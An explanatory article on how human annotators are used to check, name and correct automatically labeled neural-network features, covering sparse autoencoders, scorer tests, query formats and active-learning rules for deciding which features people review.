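# Using limited human attention in interactive interpretability

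## Features, labels and the people asked to check them

Interpretability is the study of which patterns the internal parts of a trained neural network respond to, and how those parts produce the output. Much of the work is now automated. Software splits a model's internal activity into units, one language model writes a short description of each unit, and another tests the description. Interactive interpretability adds people at chosen points to confirm, correct or write descriptions. People are slow and there can be millions of units, so the main design problem is how to use limited human attention well.

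### From neurons to features

A feature is a unit inside a network, either a single neuron or a learned direction, that responds to some pattern in the input. At any one point in a model, the activity is a list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed weighted mix of those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires a feature for a concept to influence what the model does where that concept is concerned. Most automatic labeling is based only on what a feature responds to.

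Single neurons are often poor units of analysis. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random learned directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model of that year. The neurons were clearly harder to interpret, and a typical one fired in several unrelated contexts. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions almost at right angles to each other. Barez and colleagues still count this as a hypothesis.

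A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo the packing. It takes the model's activity $x$ at one place and rewrites it as a few active features out of many. The first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activity:

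$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimizes the following sum, averaged over a large body of text:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting how strongly, so minimizing the loss leaves most features at zero. In the smallest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, which had about a million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or a piece of a word).

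### A feature that fires on "rihgt"

Training an SAE produces a numbered list of unlabeled directions, and someone still has to work out what each one detects. Feature 1013764 in that smallest SAE illustrates this process.

Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short Python function for adding two numbers, with one variable misspelled as "rihgt". The feature was active at the misspelling. A passage like this, with the tokens where the feature is active highlighted, is called an activating example. Activating examples are the main evidence available to anyone labeling a feature.

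This example alone suggests the label "misspelled words". The researchers tried the same typo in two other programming languages, C and Scheme, and the feature fired again. It did not fire when they put "rihgt" into a plain English request for help with walking directions, which suggested that it might detect typos in code. But it also fired on a division by zero, where every word is spelled correctly, and further examples included array overflows and attempts to add a string to an integer. The researchers concluded that the feature responds to a broad variety of errors in code, adding in a footnote that it probably doesn't cover all of them.

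They also checked how the feature affects the output. When they held its activity at three times the normal maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they forced its activity strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the result the code would have produced without the bug.

The English sentence matters because it does not activate the feature. Without it, the label "misspelled words" would have remained plausible for at least one more round.

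### Explainers and scorers

Nobody can go through a million features like that by hand, so pipelines use a language model, called the explainer, to write a short description of each feature, called the automatic label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave their explainer 40 activating examples per feature. Each example was 32 tokens long, with delimiters around the active tokens and a list of activation strengths after the text. Using only the strongest activations produced concise, specific labels that failed on weaker ones, while sampling evenly across the whole range could produce labels too broad to be useful.

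Vague labels are easy to find. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features, lists one from the model Llama 3.1 8B that GPT-4o mini automatically labeled "specific word forms and linguistic structures, particularly focusing on typos and grammatical variations". This label is vague because almost any sentence contains a specific word form.

A scorer is a language model that tests how well a label predicts the feature's activity on passages the explainer has not seen. Two tests matter most:

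- In detection, the scorer gets the label and a set of whole passages, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the scorer has to decide whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes. For feature 1013764, a correct item would have the marks around "rihgt" in the Python code. A wrong item would have them around arbitrary words in a passage where the feature is silent.

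Simulation, an older test that takes more compute, has the scorer predict the strength of the activation token by token. Paulo and colleagues compared all three tests with human judgment, and the agreement was decent but far from complete. People rated on a four-point scale how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages, and the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

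Both detection and fuzzing depend heavily on the passages where the feature is inactive. Suppose the label for 1013764 were "mistakes of any kind", which fits every activating example. English prose with a typo would show that this label is too broad, but short random passages seldom contain typos, so the label would get a high score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test that adds passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires. If the model has a neighboring feature for typos in prose, this test has a fair chance of catching the labeling error.

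### Three requests, and who answers them

The least demanding task for an annotator, who may be anyone from a crowdworker to a specialist, is to confirm a label. The annotator sees the label next to some activating examples and decides whether it fits. Researchers use the answers to accept or reject labels and to judge how far they can rely on the automatic scores. Researchers often judge the labels themselves. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two of the paper's authors, both experienced with SAEs, rated model-written interpretations without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings.

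An annotator naming a feature gets the examples without a label and writes one. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes this as a way to create a reference for comparison with automatic labels. In one project it cites, annotators gave several concepts to each neuron that responded to more than one thing. The experts who worked on feature 1013764 were also naming it, but they could invent their own test passages, which most annotators can't do.

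Correcting means changing something that is already wrong, either a feature's label or a value inside a prediction. An annotator might change a label from "misspelled words" to "errors in code" so that later users of the feature get the better description. Values can be corrected in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of named concepts from its input and then computes its answer from them. In an intervention, a person replaces a wrongly predicted concept value with the right one, and the model recomputes its answer. The natural person to ask is someone who knows the subject matter, even if they know nothing about neural networks. Each intervention corrects one answer.

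Feldhus and Kopf note that researchers who study model internals use human evaluation less than those in neighboring areas of language processing. They suspect this is because deciding what a unit with several meanings does is hard and costly, and because researchers have mostly written their explanations for experts who are debugging a model.

### Why people are still asked

People still have a role in checking labels, even when one language model writes them and another grades them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for finding faulty labels, calls this automatic arrangement a self-referential loop. If the explainer and the scorer share a misreading, a bad label gets a good score, and no later step in the pipeline catches the error. Nor is there a set of correct labels to compare against, because the SAE learned its features without labels and nobody decided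 in advance what feature 1013764 would mean.

Human review can reveal bad automatic labels that a model judge treats as correct. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a language model judged new descriptions of features by comparing them with the existing automatic labels. People then reviewed 100 cases that the judge had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of these failures to poor automatic labels, 11% to mistakes by the judge, and 18% to features that fire too rarely to characterize. Only 27% were errors in the new descriptions. Because these cases all had the lowest score, the 43.5% figure doesn't estimate how many labels are bad overall.

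The scores also have problems. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of the small model GPT-2. The code that built the test items put more marks on passages where the feature was silent (3.6 on average) than on passages where it was active (1.9). A rule that counts marks and ignores the label reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on active and silent passages) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. Chen supplied the first rule with the number of marks on the silent passages, but a version without that information still beat the scorers on 500 fresh GPT-2 features, by 0.902 to 0.844. On a second model, Gemma, the version without that information had no clear advantage.

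Chen found no sign that the scorers used the mark count, and no proof that the resulting rankings of features are wrong. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence about the quality of a label, because a scorer can get a higher score while ignoring the label.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that feature rankings can be unstable. They scored the same features repeatedly while varying one part of the pipeline at a time. Detection was the most stable of their four measures, but when they drew a fresh random set of examples from the same body of text, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as chance would predict. They judged fuzzing unreliable under every variation, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed well with human raters. Both results may hold, because the two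 teams used different models and one measured repeatability while the other measured agreement with people. The instability is a problem for anyone who wants to send only the low-scoring features to a human.

In *C²R* (2026), however, three annotators recruited at a university repeated the scoring task on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5 mini, the usual scorer, matched them 97.3% of the time, and the scores derived from people and from the model correlated at 0.74. A language model therefore seems to apply a label to a passage much as a person would, and paying people to repeat the scoring seems mostly a waste. But the scoring task is narrow, and a careful person given the label "mistakes of any kind" and the usual random passages would also pass that label.

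Using different models to write and test labels helps somewhat. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small each write labels and test the other's, which guards against a model agreeing with its own phrasing. It doesn't protect against errors that both models make, and Kim and colleagues warn that agreement among explainers may reflect shared biases.

People don't know the correct labels either. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that some of what a network represents may have no natural description in human terms, and even the experts who studied feature 1013764 did not claim a complete account of it. Human answers are still useful as a check because people probably make different mistakes from those of a language model. Barez and colleagues propose that experts review a random sample of automatic labels, for example 5%, which would be 50,000 labels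 for a million features.

### The active learning loop

Active learning is a way of getting more out of fewer answers. An algorithm chooses which items people label next, aiming for the ones that will most improve a model trained on the labels. The procedure goes round in a loop:

1. It starts with a pool of unlabeled items. Here these could be features with their automatic labels and scores, and the model in training could be a classifier that predicts whether a label is right.
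2. A selection rule ranks the pool. A simple one picks the feature for which the classifier's predicted probability is closest to 0.5, where it is least sure.
3. The system puts a query about that feature to an annotator.
4. The annotator answers, and the answer joins the training data.
5. The classifier retrains, its predictions shift, and the ranking changes with them.
6. A stopping rule decides whether to go round again. It might end the loop when the budget of human hours runs out, or when new answers have stopped changing the predictions.

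Textbook versions assume that the annotator's answer is true. This assumption does little harm when people label photographs of cats, but it is a real problem when they label features because, as Kim and colleagues point out, whether a label is faithful is itself a matter of human assessment. A loop of this kind has to handle answers that are scarce and sometimes wrong.

Anyone building an interactive interpretability system must decide what to ask annotators and which features to ask about or, in a concept bottleneck model, which predicted concepts to have a person correct. They must also choose which passages to show and how to combine the answers when annotators disagree. The automatic label can appear before the examples, after them or never, and the order may sway the annotator's judgment. Builders also need to set the length of each session, because people tire and rare cases are easy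 to miss. Finally, they must work out how well a few hundred answers generalize to the thousands of features no one has looked at, and whether the process is still affordable on a large model.

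## What people are asked, and how much an answer tells

Interfaces for confirming, naming and correcting can look quite different. An annotator might click "relevant" or "irrelevant", pick a category from a list, choose between two images, type a name into an empty box or drag examples into order. The format affects how long an answer takes, how much information it gives the system and how easily software can use it.

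### Judging relevance

An annotator can sometimes give a useful answer without working out exactly what a feature detects. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents SHIFT, a method for classifiers that have learned a shortcut. In SHIFT, the annotator answers a simpler question, whether the feature has anything to do with the task.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

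SHIFT has four steps:

1. Software estimates how much the classifier's error on the training data would change if it held each SAE feature at zero, and keeps the features with large effects. In this experiment it kept 67, which together make up the classifier's circuit.
2. A person inspects each feature in the circuit. The screen shows the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and the tokens whose predicted probability changes most when software switches the feature off. The answer is either relevant or irrelevant.
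3. The software holds the irrelevant features at zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, the classifier trains again on the same biased data, to recover any accuracy lost in step 3.

An intervention in a concept bottleneck model corrects one prediction, whereas removing a feature changes every prediction that depended on it. Marks and colleagues judged the 67 features themselves and marked 55 as irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match gender instead of profession, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives profession accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups.

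| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The "feature skyline" replaces the person with a rule that has more information. It removes the 55 circuit features that most affect gender accuracy on the balanced set, whose labels SHIFT never uses. Human judgment matched this rule on profession accuracy and beat it by 13 points on the worst group. Perhaps the rule removes some features that help predict profession as well as gender.

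In principle, SHIFT works even if nobody knows in advance what the shortcut is. This experiment is a weak test of that, because the judges had set up the gender shortcut themselves and knew what to look for. It also covers only one task and one very small model.

Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with neurons but gave up because essentially none were interpretable, so they couldn't tell which ones to remove. Later researchers kept the SAE features and had language models do the judging.

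### Sorting into fixed categories

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked crowdworkers a similar question about image classifiers. They used ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They call a feature core for a class if it detects something that is always part of the object, and spurious if it detects something that only tends to appear alongside the object, like the fingers in photographs of band-aids.

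A feature can be core for one class and spurious for another, as a mountain detector is for "volcano" and "ski" respectively. Each query therefore paired one class with one feature. The features were neurons in the last layer before the output of a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, because earlier work had found such neurons easier to interpret. That layer has 2,048 neurons, so Singla and Feizi used only the five that contributed most, on average, to the network's score for each class.

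The worker saw two panels. One showed five photographs that strongly activated the feature, heatmaps of the active regions, and versions of the photographs that software had altered to activate the feature even more. The other gave the class's name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three sample photographs. The worker then said whether the heatmaps highlighted part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Five workers answered each query. The pair of class and feature counted as spurious if most of them chose "separate object" or "background", and as core if most chose "main object".

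The first round covered 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs. Workers judged 1,000 of them core and 160 spurious. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five features were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes. Of the 3,840 new pairs, about 3,370 were core and 470 spurious, bringing the totals to 4,370 core and 630 spurious.

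Software then applied each verdict to many more photographs, choosing those in the same class that activated the feature most and using the heatmap to mark the relevant region. This only works if the heatmaps keep highlighting the same thing. In 2021, a second group of workers tested this by comparing the five strongest and five weakest of the top 65 photographs for each spurious pair, and a majority saw the same attribute in 152 of 160 cases (95%). The 2022 test was harder, with 15 photographs from the top 260, and covered all 5,000 pairs. The success rate was 95.26% overall, with 96.48% for core features but only 86.83% for spurious ones, which matter more to anyone using the dataset to find shortcuts.

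None of these rates measures whether the workers were right to call a feature core or spurious. If a majority misjudged a feature with consistent heatmaps, the pair would still pass.

The labels were useful for testing classifiers. Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions of photographs of drakes (male ducks) and measured how often a standard network still recognized the birds. Accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when the noise was on any spurious region, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it was on any core region, such as the bird's head.

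Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, then used the 5,000 labels to sort the photographs within each class. They scored each photograph $x$ by how strongly it activated the spurious features of its class:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that workers judged spurious for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activity of feature $i$ on photograph $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activity over the class. A photograph of an otter in rippling water gets a high score, and one of an otter on land gets a low score. All 89 models tested did worse on the low-scoring photographs, and retraining a model's last layer on those photographs narrowed the gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

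Wang and colleagues think software could take over the interpretation from the workers where cost is the main concern, but they prefer to keep a person involved, partly because someone has to decide which cues a model should ignore. For "matchstick", for example, Singla and colleagues count the flame as spurious but note that it is real evidence that a match is present.

### Matching and intruder tests

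In some queries, the system already has the right answer because it has recorded how strongly each image activates the feature. How often people pick the right image shows whether the examples give them a usable idea of the feature, though their picks add no new information about the images. A pipeline can use this success rate to compare sets of features, or to set aside features that nobody seems to understand.

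Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a large experiment of this kind on 767 features from nine vision models, using the networks' own units rather than SAE features. Crowdworkers saw nine reference images that activated a feature strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it least on the other. They had to pick which of two new images in the middle activated the feature more, and rate their confidence on a three-point scale. After a practice round, each worker did 40 real trials with five easy attention checks mixed in. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

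With ordinary photographs as reference images, workers were right about 80% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so if workers either recognized the pattern or guessed, they recognized it in only about 60% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest. Synthetic images, which software had optimized to activate the feature, helped less than photographs did for every model where the researchers compared the two.

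That version of the task was as easy as possible, because the two images in the middle came from the extreme ends of the feature's range. The researchers repeated it for two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activity. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell close to chance. People had apparently learned what the images that activated the feature most strongly had in common, but little about the rest of the feature's behavior. Language models have a similar problem when they write labels from only the strongest activations.

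Zimmermann and colleagues mainly tested whether larger models or larger training sets had made features easier to understand, and found that neither had. No newer model beat GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old. Results for single features were less precise than the overall figures. About 30 people judged each feature, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The researchers published the responses so that others could develop automated measures that agree with people.

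In an intruder test, an annotator sees several examples of one feature mixed with one that doesn't belong, and tries to pick it out. For feature 1013764, the examples might be four snippets of faulty code and one that runs correctly. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, used this test to compare a new image classifier with an older one, both of which learn their own concepts. They also asked people to pick the image that best completed a set. Each of the 72 participants answered 18 questions. With the new classifier's concepts, people were up to 25% more accurate at finding the intruder and up to 64% more accurate at completing the set. A poor score on these tests can therefore be due more to the features than to the annotators.

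### Free naming

A name typed by a person can go straight into a catalog of features, which makes it the most directly useful answer. It is also the hardest to grade, because two people can describe the same feature in different words. Researchers usually handle this by having a language model turn each name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity between two lists, which is close to 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction.

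De Santis and colleagues compared the names that different people gave to the same concept and found that similarity was up to 0.35 higher for the new classifier's concepts. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained an SAE on the activity of an image model, asked people to name its features in one or two words, and measured how close these names came to the automatic labels. In a separate test of about 1,000 features, five crowdworkers per feature rated how consistent the examples looked, from 1 (not consistent) to 5 (completely consistent). Wittenmayer and colleagues found the features highly consistent.

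A high similarity score doesn't guarantee a good name. If everyone writes "animal" for a feature that detects only wet dogs, they agree perfectly on a label that is too broad. The scores also don't show how often people can't find any name for a feature.

People almost always failed to interpret the neurons in the profession classifier, but Marks and colleagues interpreted all 67 SAE features in its circuit well enough to judge them. In Salient ImageNet, a majority of workers saw one consistent attribute in about 95% of pairs, and people can probably name an attribute that most of them can see.

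Both of these high rates come from favorably selected features. The Salient ImageNet features were the most important ones for each class, in a network chosen for its interpretable neurons, and workers saw each feature on photographs of one class at a time. In a separate test by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated SAE features from circuits as more interpretable than randomly chosen ones. Zimmermann and colleagues picked their features at random, so the 60% recognition rate implied by their easiest task is probably a better guide to what annotators will find in an unfiltered list of neurons. We can't infer a comparable rate for random SAE features in a language model from these results.

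### The information in a yes/no answer

Information theory can be used to compare these queries by how many bits of information each answer gives. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely outcomes.

Suppose that a label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that an annotator who checks it makes a mistake with probability $e$. Before the answer, the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. If the annotator then approves the label, it is right with probability $1-e$ and wrong with probability $e$. The uncertainty that remains is the entropy of those two probabilities:

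$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

By symmetry, the same amount remains if the annotator rejects the label. The answer has therefore removed

$$I = 1 - H(e)$$

bits. Someone who never makes mistakes provides the full bit, and someone who flips a coin provides nothing. For an error rate of 13%, a figure from work on combining noisy answers, $H(0.13)$ is about 0.56 and the answer is worth about 0.44 bits. An apparently modest error rate destroys more than half of the information.

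Answers are worth even less when one outcome is much more common. Let $p$ be the probability that the true answer is "yes". The annotator then says yes with probability

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

and the information in the answer is $H(q) - H(e)$. In Salient ImageNet, 630 of 5,000 pairs were spurious, so $p$ is about 0.126. Even a perfect worker would provide only 0.55 bits per pair, because "core" is usually the right guess anyway. With a 13% error rate, this falls to about 0.21 bits. A pipeline can get more out of each answer by asking about features whose status is closer to an even bet.

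Bits measure how much uncertainty an answer removes, but not how much that uncertainty matters. All the human judgments in SHIFT add up to at most 67 bits, yet they raised the classifier's accuracy at predicting professions from 61.9% to 88.5% before any retraining. The answers had this much effect because the software had already picked out the features the classifier relied on.

### Picking and ranking examples

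A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, so a query must allow more possible answers to collect more information. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) studies two such queries. In a selection query, the annotator sees a list of words, picks the most positive (or most negative) one and labels it as positive or negative. In a ranking query, the annotator puts the whole list in order and marks where the positive words end.

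The system uses the answers to learn a classifier. Each word has an embedding $x_i$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the classifier is a direction $\theta$ that separates positive words from negative ones. The method assumes that a word seems more positive the further it lies along $\theta$, give or take some random noise. The probability that an annotator picks word $i$ as the most positive in a set $S$ is then

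$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(k\, x_i \cdot \theta)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(k\, x_j \cdot \theta)}$$

where $k$ is larger when people distinguish the words more reliably. After each answer, the system shifts its estimate of $\theta$ toward directions that make the answer more probable. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, first from the whole set and then from what remains.

With four words, a selection query has eight possible answers (four words times two labels), so each answer gives at most 3 bits. A ranking query has 120 possible answers (24 orders times five places to put the dividing line), so each gives at most 6.9 bits. The table shows how this affected learning time when the system chose the words actively. The last column multiplies the number of answers by the time each one takes.

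| Query | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four and label | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the line | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking cuts the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%. Selection needs more answers than ranking but saves slightly more time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore had the system choose the query with the most expected information per second. They report that this reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with active learning from labels alone. With their interface, the best query by this measure was a ranking of ten words. The timing experiment covered only sets of two to eight, so the estimate for ten assumes that response time keeps growing linearly.

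Only the response times came from people answering these queries. The researchers simulated the answers from existing human ratings of the words. Real annotators may make more mistakes, especially when ranking. Of the 101 people in the timing experiment, 18 failed at least one attention check on the selection queries and 38 failed at least one on the ranking queries, although the checks used the same easy pairs of words. The simulated answers contain no such slips, so the 57% figure is probably optimistic.

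For features, the savings would depend heavily on reading time. Each extra word added only 0.63 seconds to a selection query because a word takes almost no time to read, but a feature comes with a page of activating examples. Suppose an annotator needs a minute to study one feature and a few seconds to answer. Four separate yes/no questions then take about four minutes and yield at most 4 bits. Picking one feature out of four and labeling it takes about as long, because the annotator still has to study all four, but yields at most 3 bits, so selection loses its advantage. Ranking could still be more efficient if people can keep four features in mind well enough to compare them.

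The method also needs a single scale on which the items differ, and an embedding that follows that scale. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues checked this for word ratings, the attractiveness of landscape photographs, and how young faces look. An annotator could rank features by how badly their labels fit, but it is unclear what embedding would track label fit. Ranking passages for a single feature looks more promising. The passages are short, the annotator needs to understand only one feature, and the system can compare the ranking with the feature activity it has already recorded. If someone working from the label "misspelled words" ranks a typo in an English letter above a division by zero in Python, but feature 1013764 responds to the division by zero and not to the typo, the label is wrong.

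## Choosing which features to show

At a minute per feature, one person working full time would need about eight years to check a million automatic labels. Interactive systems therefore use a selection rule to put the most useful features first. Different rules can rank the same features very differently.

### Importance and uncertainty

A natural place to start is with the features that most affect the model's output, as SHIFT does. The importance of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's error when software holds that feature at zero:

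$$I_i = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(L_{i=0}(x_n) - L(x_n)\bigr)\right|$$

Here $L(x_n)$ is the model's error on text $x_n$, and $L_{i=0}(x_n)$ is its error on the same text without the feature.

Importance doesn't depend on the label, so an annotator may spend a whole session approving labels that were already right. Averaging over texts also gives a low rank to features that matter a lot on rare inputs. A feature that changes the error by 2 units but is active on only one text in 10,000 has an importance of 0.0002, so it ranks below a feature that changes the error by 0.001 on every text.

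Uncertainty rules need a classifier that gives a probability $p_c$ to each possible answer $c$, for example "right", "too broad" and "wrong". Doucet, Estermann and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Diversity and Uncertainty in Active learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training*, describe three common ones:

- Least confidence picks the feature whose most probable answer has the lowest probability, $\max_c p_c$.
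- Margin picks the feature with the smallest gap between its two most probable answers.
- Entropy picks the feature with the largest $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where the probabilities are most evenly spread.

All three rules give the same ranking when there are only two possible answers, but their rankings can differ when there are more. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for a feature about typos, and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for one about chemistry. Margin ranks the typo feature higher because two answers are almost tied. Least confidence and entropy rank the chemistry feature higher because no answer is very probable.

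These rules can waste time on features that nobody can interpret, since labeling other features may never reduce the classifier's uncertainty about them. They can also fill a batch with near-copies of one uncertain feature. More seriously, they miss the classifier's confident mistakes. If the classifier has learned that labels with high fuzzing scores are usually right, it will confidently predict that a bad label with a high score is right, and the label will stay at the bottom of the list.

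### Typicality and disagreement

Some rules look at how the features relate to each other. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, define an item as typical if it has close neighbors. Each item $x$ has an embedding, and its typicality is the inverse of its average distance to its $K$ nearest neighbors:

$$\text{typicality}(x) = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{NN}_K(x)} \lVert x - x_j \rVert\right)^{-1}$$

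The TypiClust method uses $K = 20$. The most typical items tend to be near-copies of each other, so TypiClust first sorts the pool into clusters. If people have already labeled 30 items and the next batch will contain 10, it makes 40 clusters, so at least 10 contain no labeled item. It then picks the most typical item from each of the 10 largest clusters without a labeled item.

For features, the embedding could be the SAE direction or a list of numbers computed from the automatic label. Using the label is risky because a wrong label places the feature among the wrong neighbors. Distances on a flat map of features are also unreliable. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, warn that squeezing thousands of dimensions into two can separate similar features and group dissimilar ones. Even with a good embedding,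 typicality doesn't indicate whether a label is wrong or whether the feature matters, and showing typical features first delays the unusual ones.

Query by committee trains several classifiers and picks the features on which they disagree most. If $V_c$ of $M$ classifiers choose answer $c$, one measure of disagreement is the entropy of the votes:

$$D = -\sum_c \frac{V_c}{M}\log_2\frac{V_c}{M}$$

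Five classifiers that split three to two have a vote entropy of 0.97 bits, and five that agree have zero. The classifiers must differ for this to work, so a common approach is to train each one on a different random resample of the labels. *Minimum-Margin Active Learning* (2019) does this with 25 classifiers and ranks each item by the smallest margin that any of them gives it. This beat the ordinary margin rule when batches were large, but a single classifier did just as well when they were small. A committee also can't catch an error that all its members make, which is quite likely when the members learn from the same few labels.

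### Expected gain per minute

None of these rules considers how long an answer takes. A rule that does so can multiply a feature's importance $I_i$ by the chance $p_i$ that its label is wrong, then divide by the minutes $t_i$ needed to check it:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{I_i\, p_i}{t_i}$$

The table applies this to three invented features.

| Feature | Importance | Chance that label is wrong | Minutes to check | Importance × chance | Score per minute |
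|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.10 | 45% | 2 | 0.045 | 0.0225 |
| C | 0.02 | 50% | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Ranking features by uncertainty puts C first, even though C hardly affects the model. Ranking by importance puts A first, even though A's label is almost certainly right. Ranking by the product of the two puts B first, because B matters a fair amount and its label is quite likely to be wrong. Dividing that product by the time each check takes puts A first again, because an annotator can check four features like A in the time it takes to check B.

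The final order is sensitive to small estimation errors. If the chance that A's label is wrong were 3.75% instead of 5%, A and B would tie, and no pipeline can estimate such small chances that precisely. Fuzzing and detection scores are weak evidence of label quality, and a classifier trained on a few dozen answers won't be much better.

The rule can also choose badly when the session is short. With exactly two minutes, it picks A and then C, which together are worth only 0.025 and leave half a minute unused, while checking B is worth 0.045. This hardly matters in a session that covers hundreds of features. A bigger limitation is that the score only counts the benefit of fixing the feature's own label. An answer about B might also improve how the classifier handles a hundred similar features, and the score doesn't include that benefit.

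Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also divided by time, but measured the gain as information about the classifier. That is a better goal when the answers are mainly training data. If the aim is to correct a catalog of labels, the selection rule also has to account for importance. Pipelines can also use several rules together, as Kim and colleagues did with three in DECODE.

### Typical items first, uncertain ones later

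The best rule also depends on how many labels the classifier already has. Hacohen and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the items fall into two regions and the classifier learns each region separately. In their example, 80% of items are in an easy region and 20% are in a hard one, where each label teaches the classifier a tenth as much. After $m_1$ labels in the easy region and $m_2$ in the hard one, the error is

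$$E = 0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}$$

Differentiating gives the rate at which the error falls as labels are added, which is $0.8\,e^{-m_1}$ in the easy region and $0.02\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}$ in the hard one. At the start, a label in the easy region therefore reduces the error 40 times as much as one in the hard region. After about five randomly chosen labels, a label in the hard region starts to reduce the error more. After ten, about eight of them in the easy region, the rates are roughly 0.0003 and 0.016, so a label in the hard region reduces the error about 60 times as much.

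Typical items belong to the easy region because each one resembles many others, so labeling one settles many cases at once. Uncertain items usually lie near the boundary between categories. Their labels help place the boundary exactly, which is useful only once the classifier has it roughly right.

Experiments on photographs fit this account. Hacohen and colleagues compared TypiClust with margin, entropy, least confidence and several more elaborate rules, adding one to ten labels per class in each round. TypiClust was well ahead. The other rules did no better than random choice, and some did worse. In a separate test with a method that also learns from unlabeled photographs, ten labels chosen by TypiClust gave 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. With more labels, uncertainty rules beat TypiClust.

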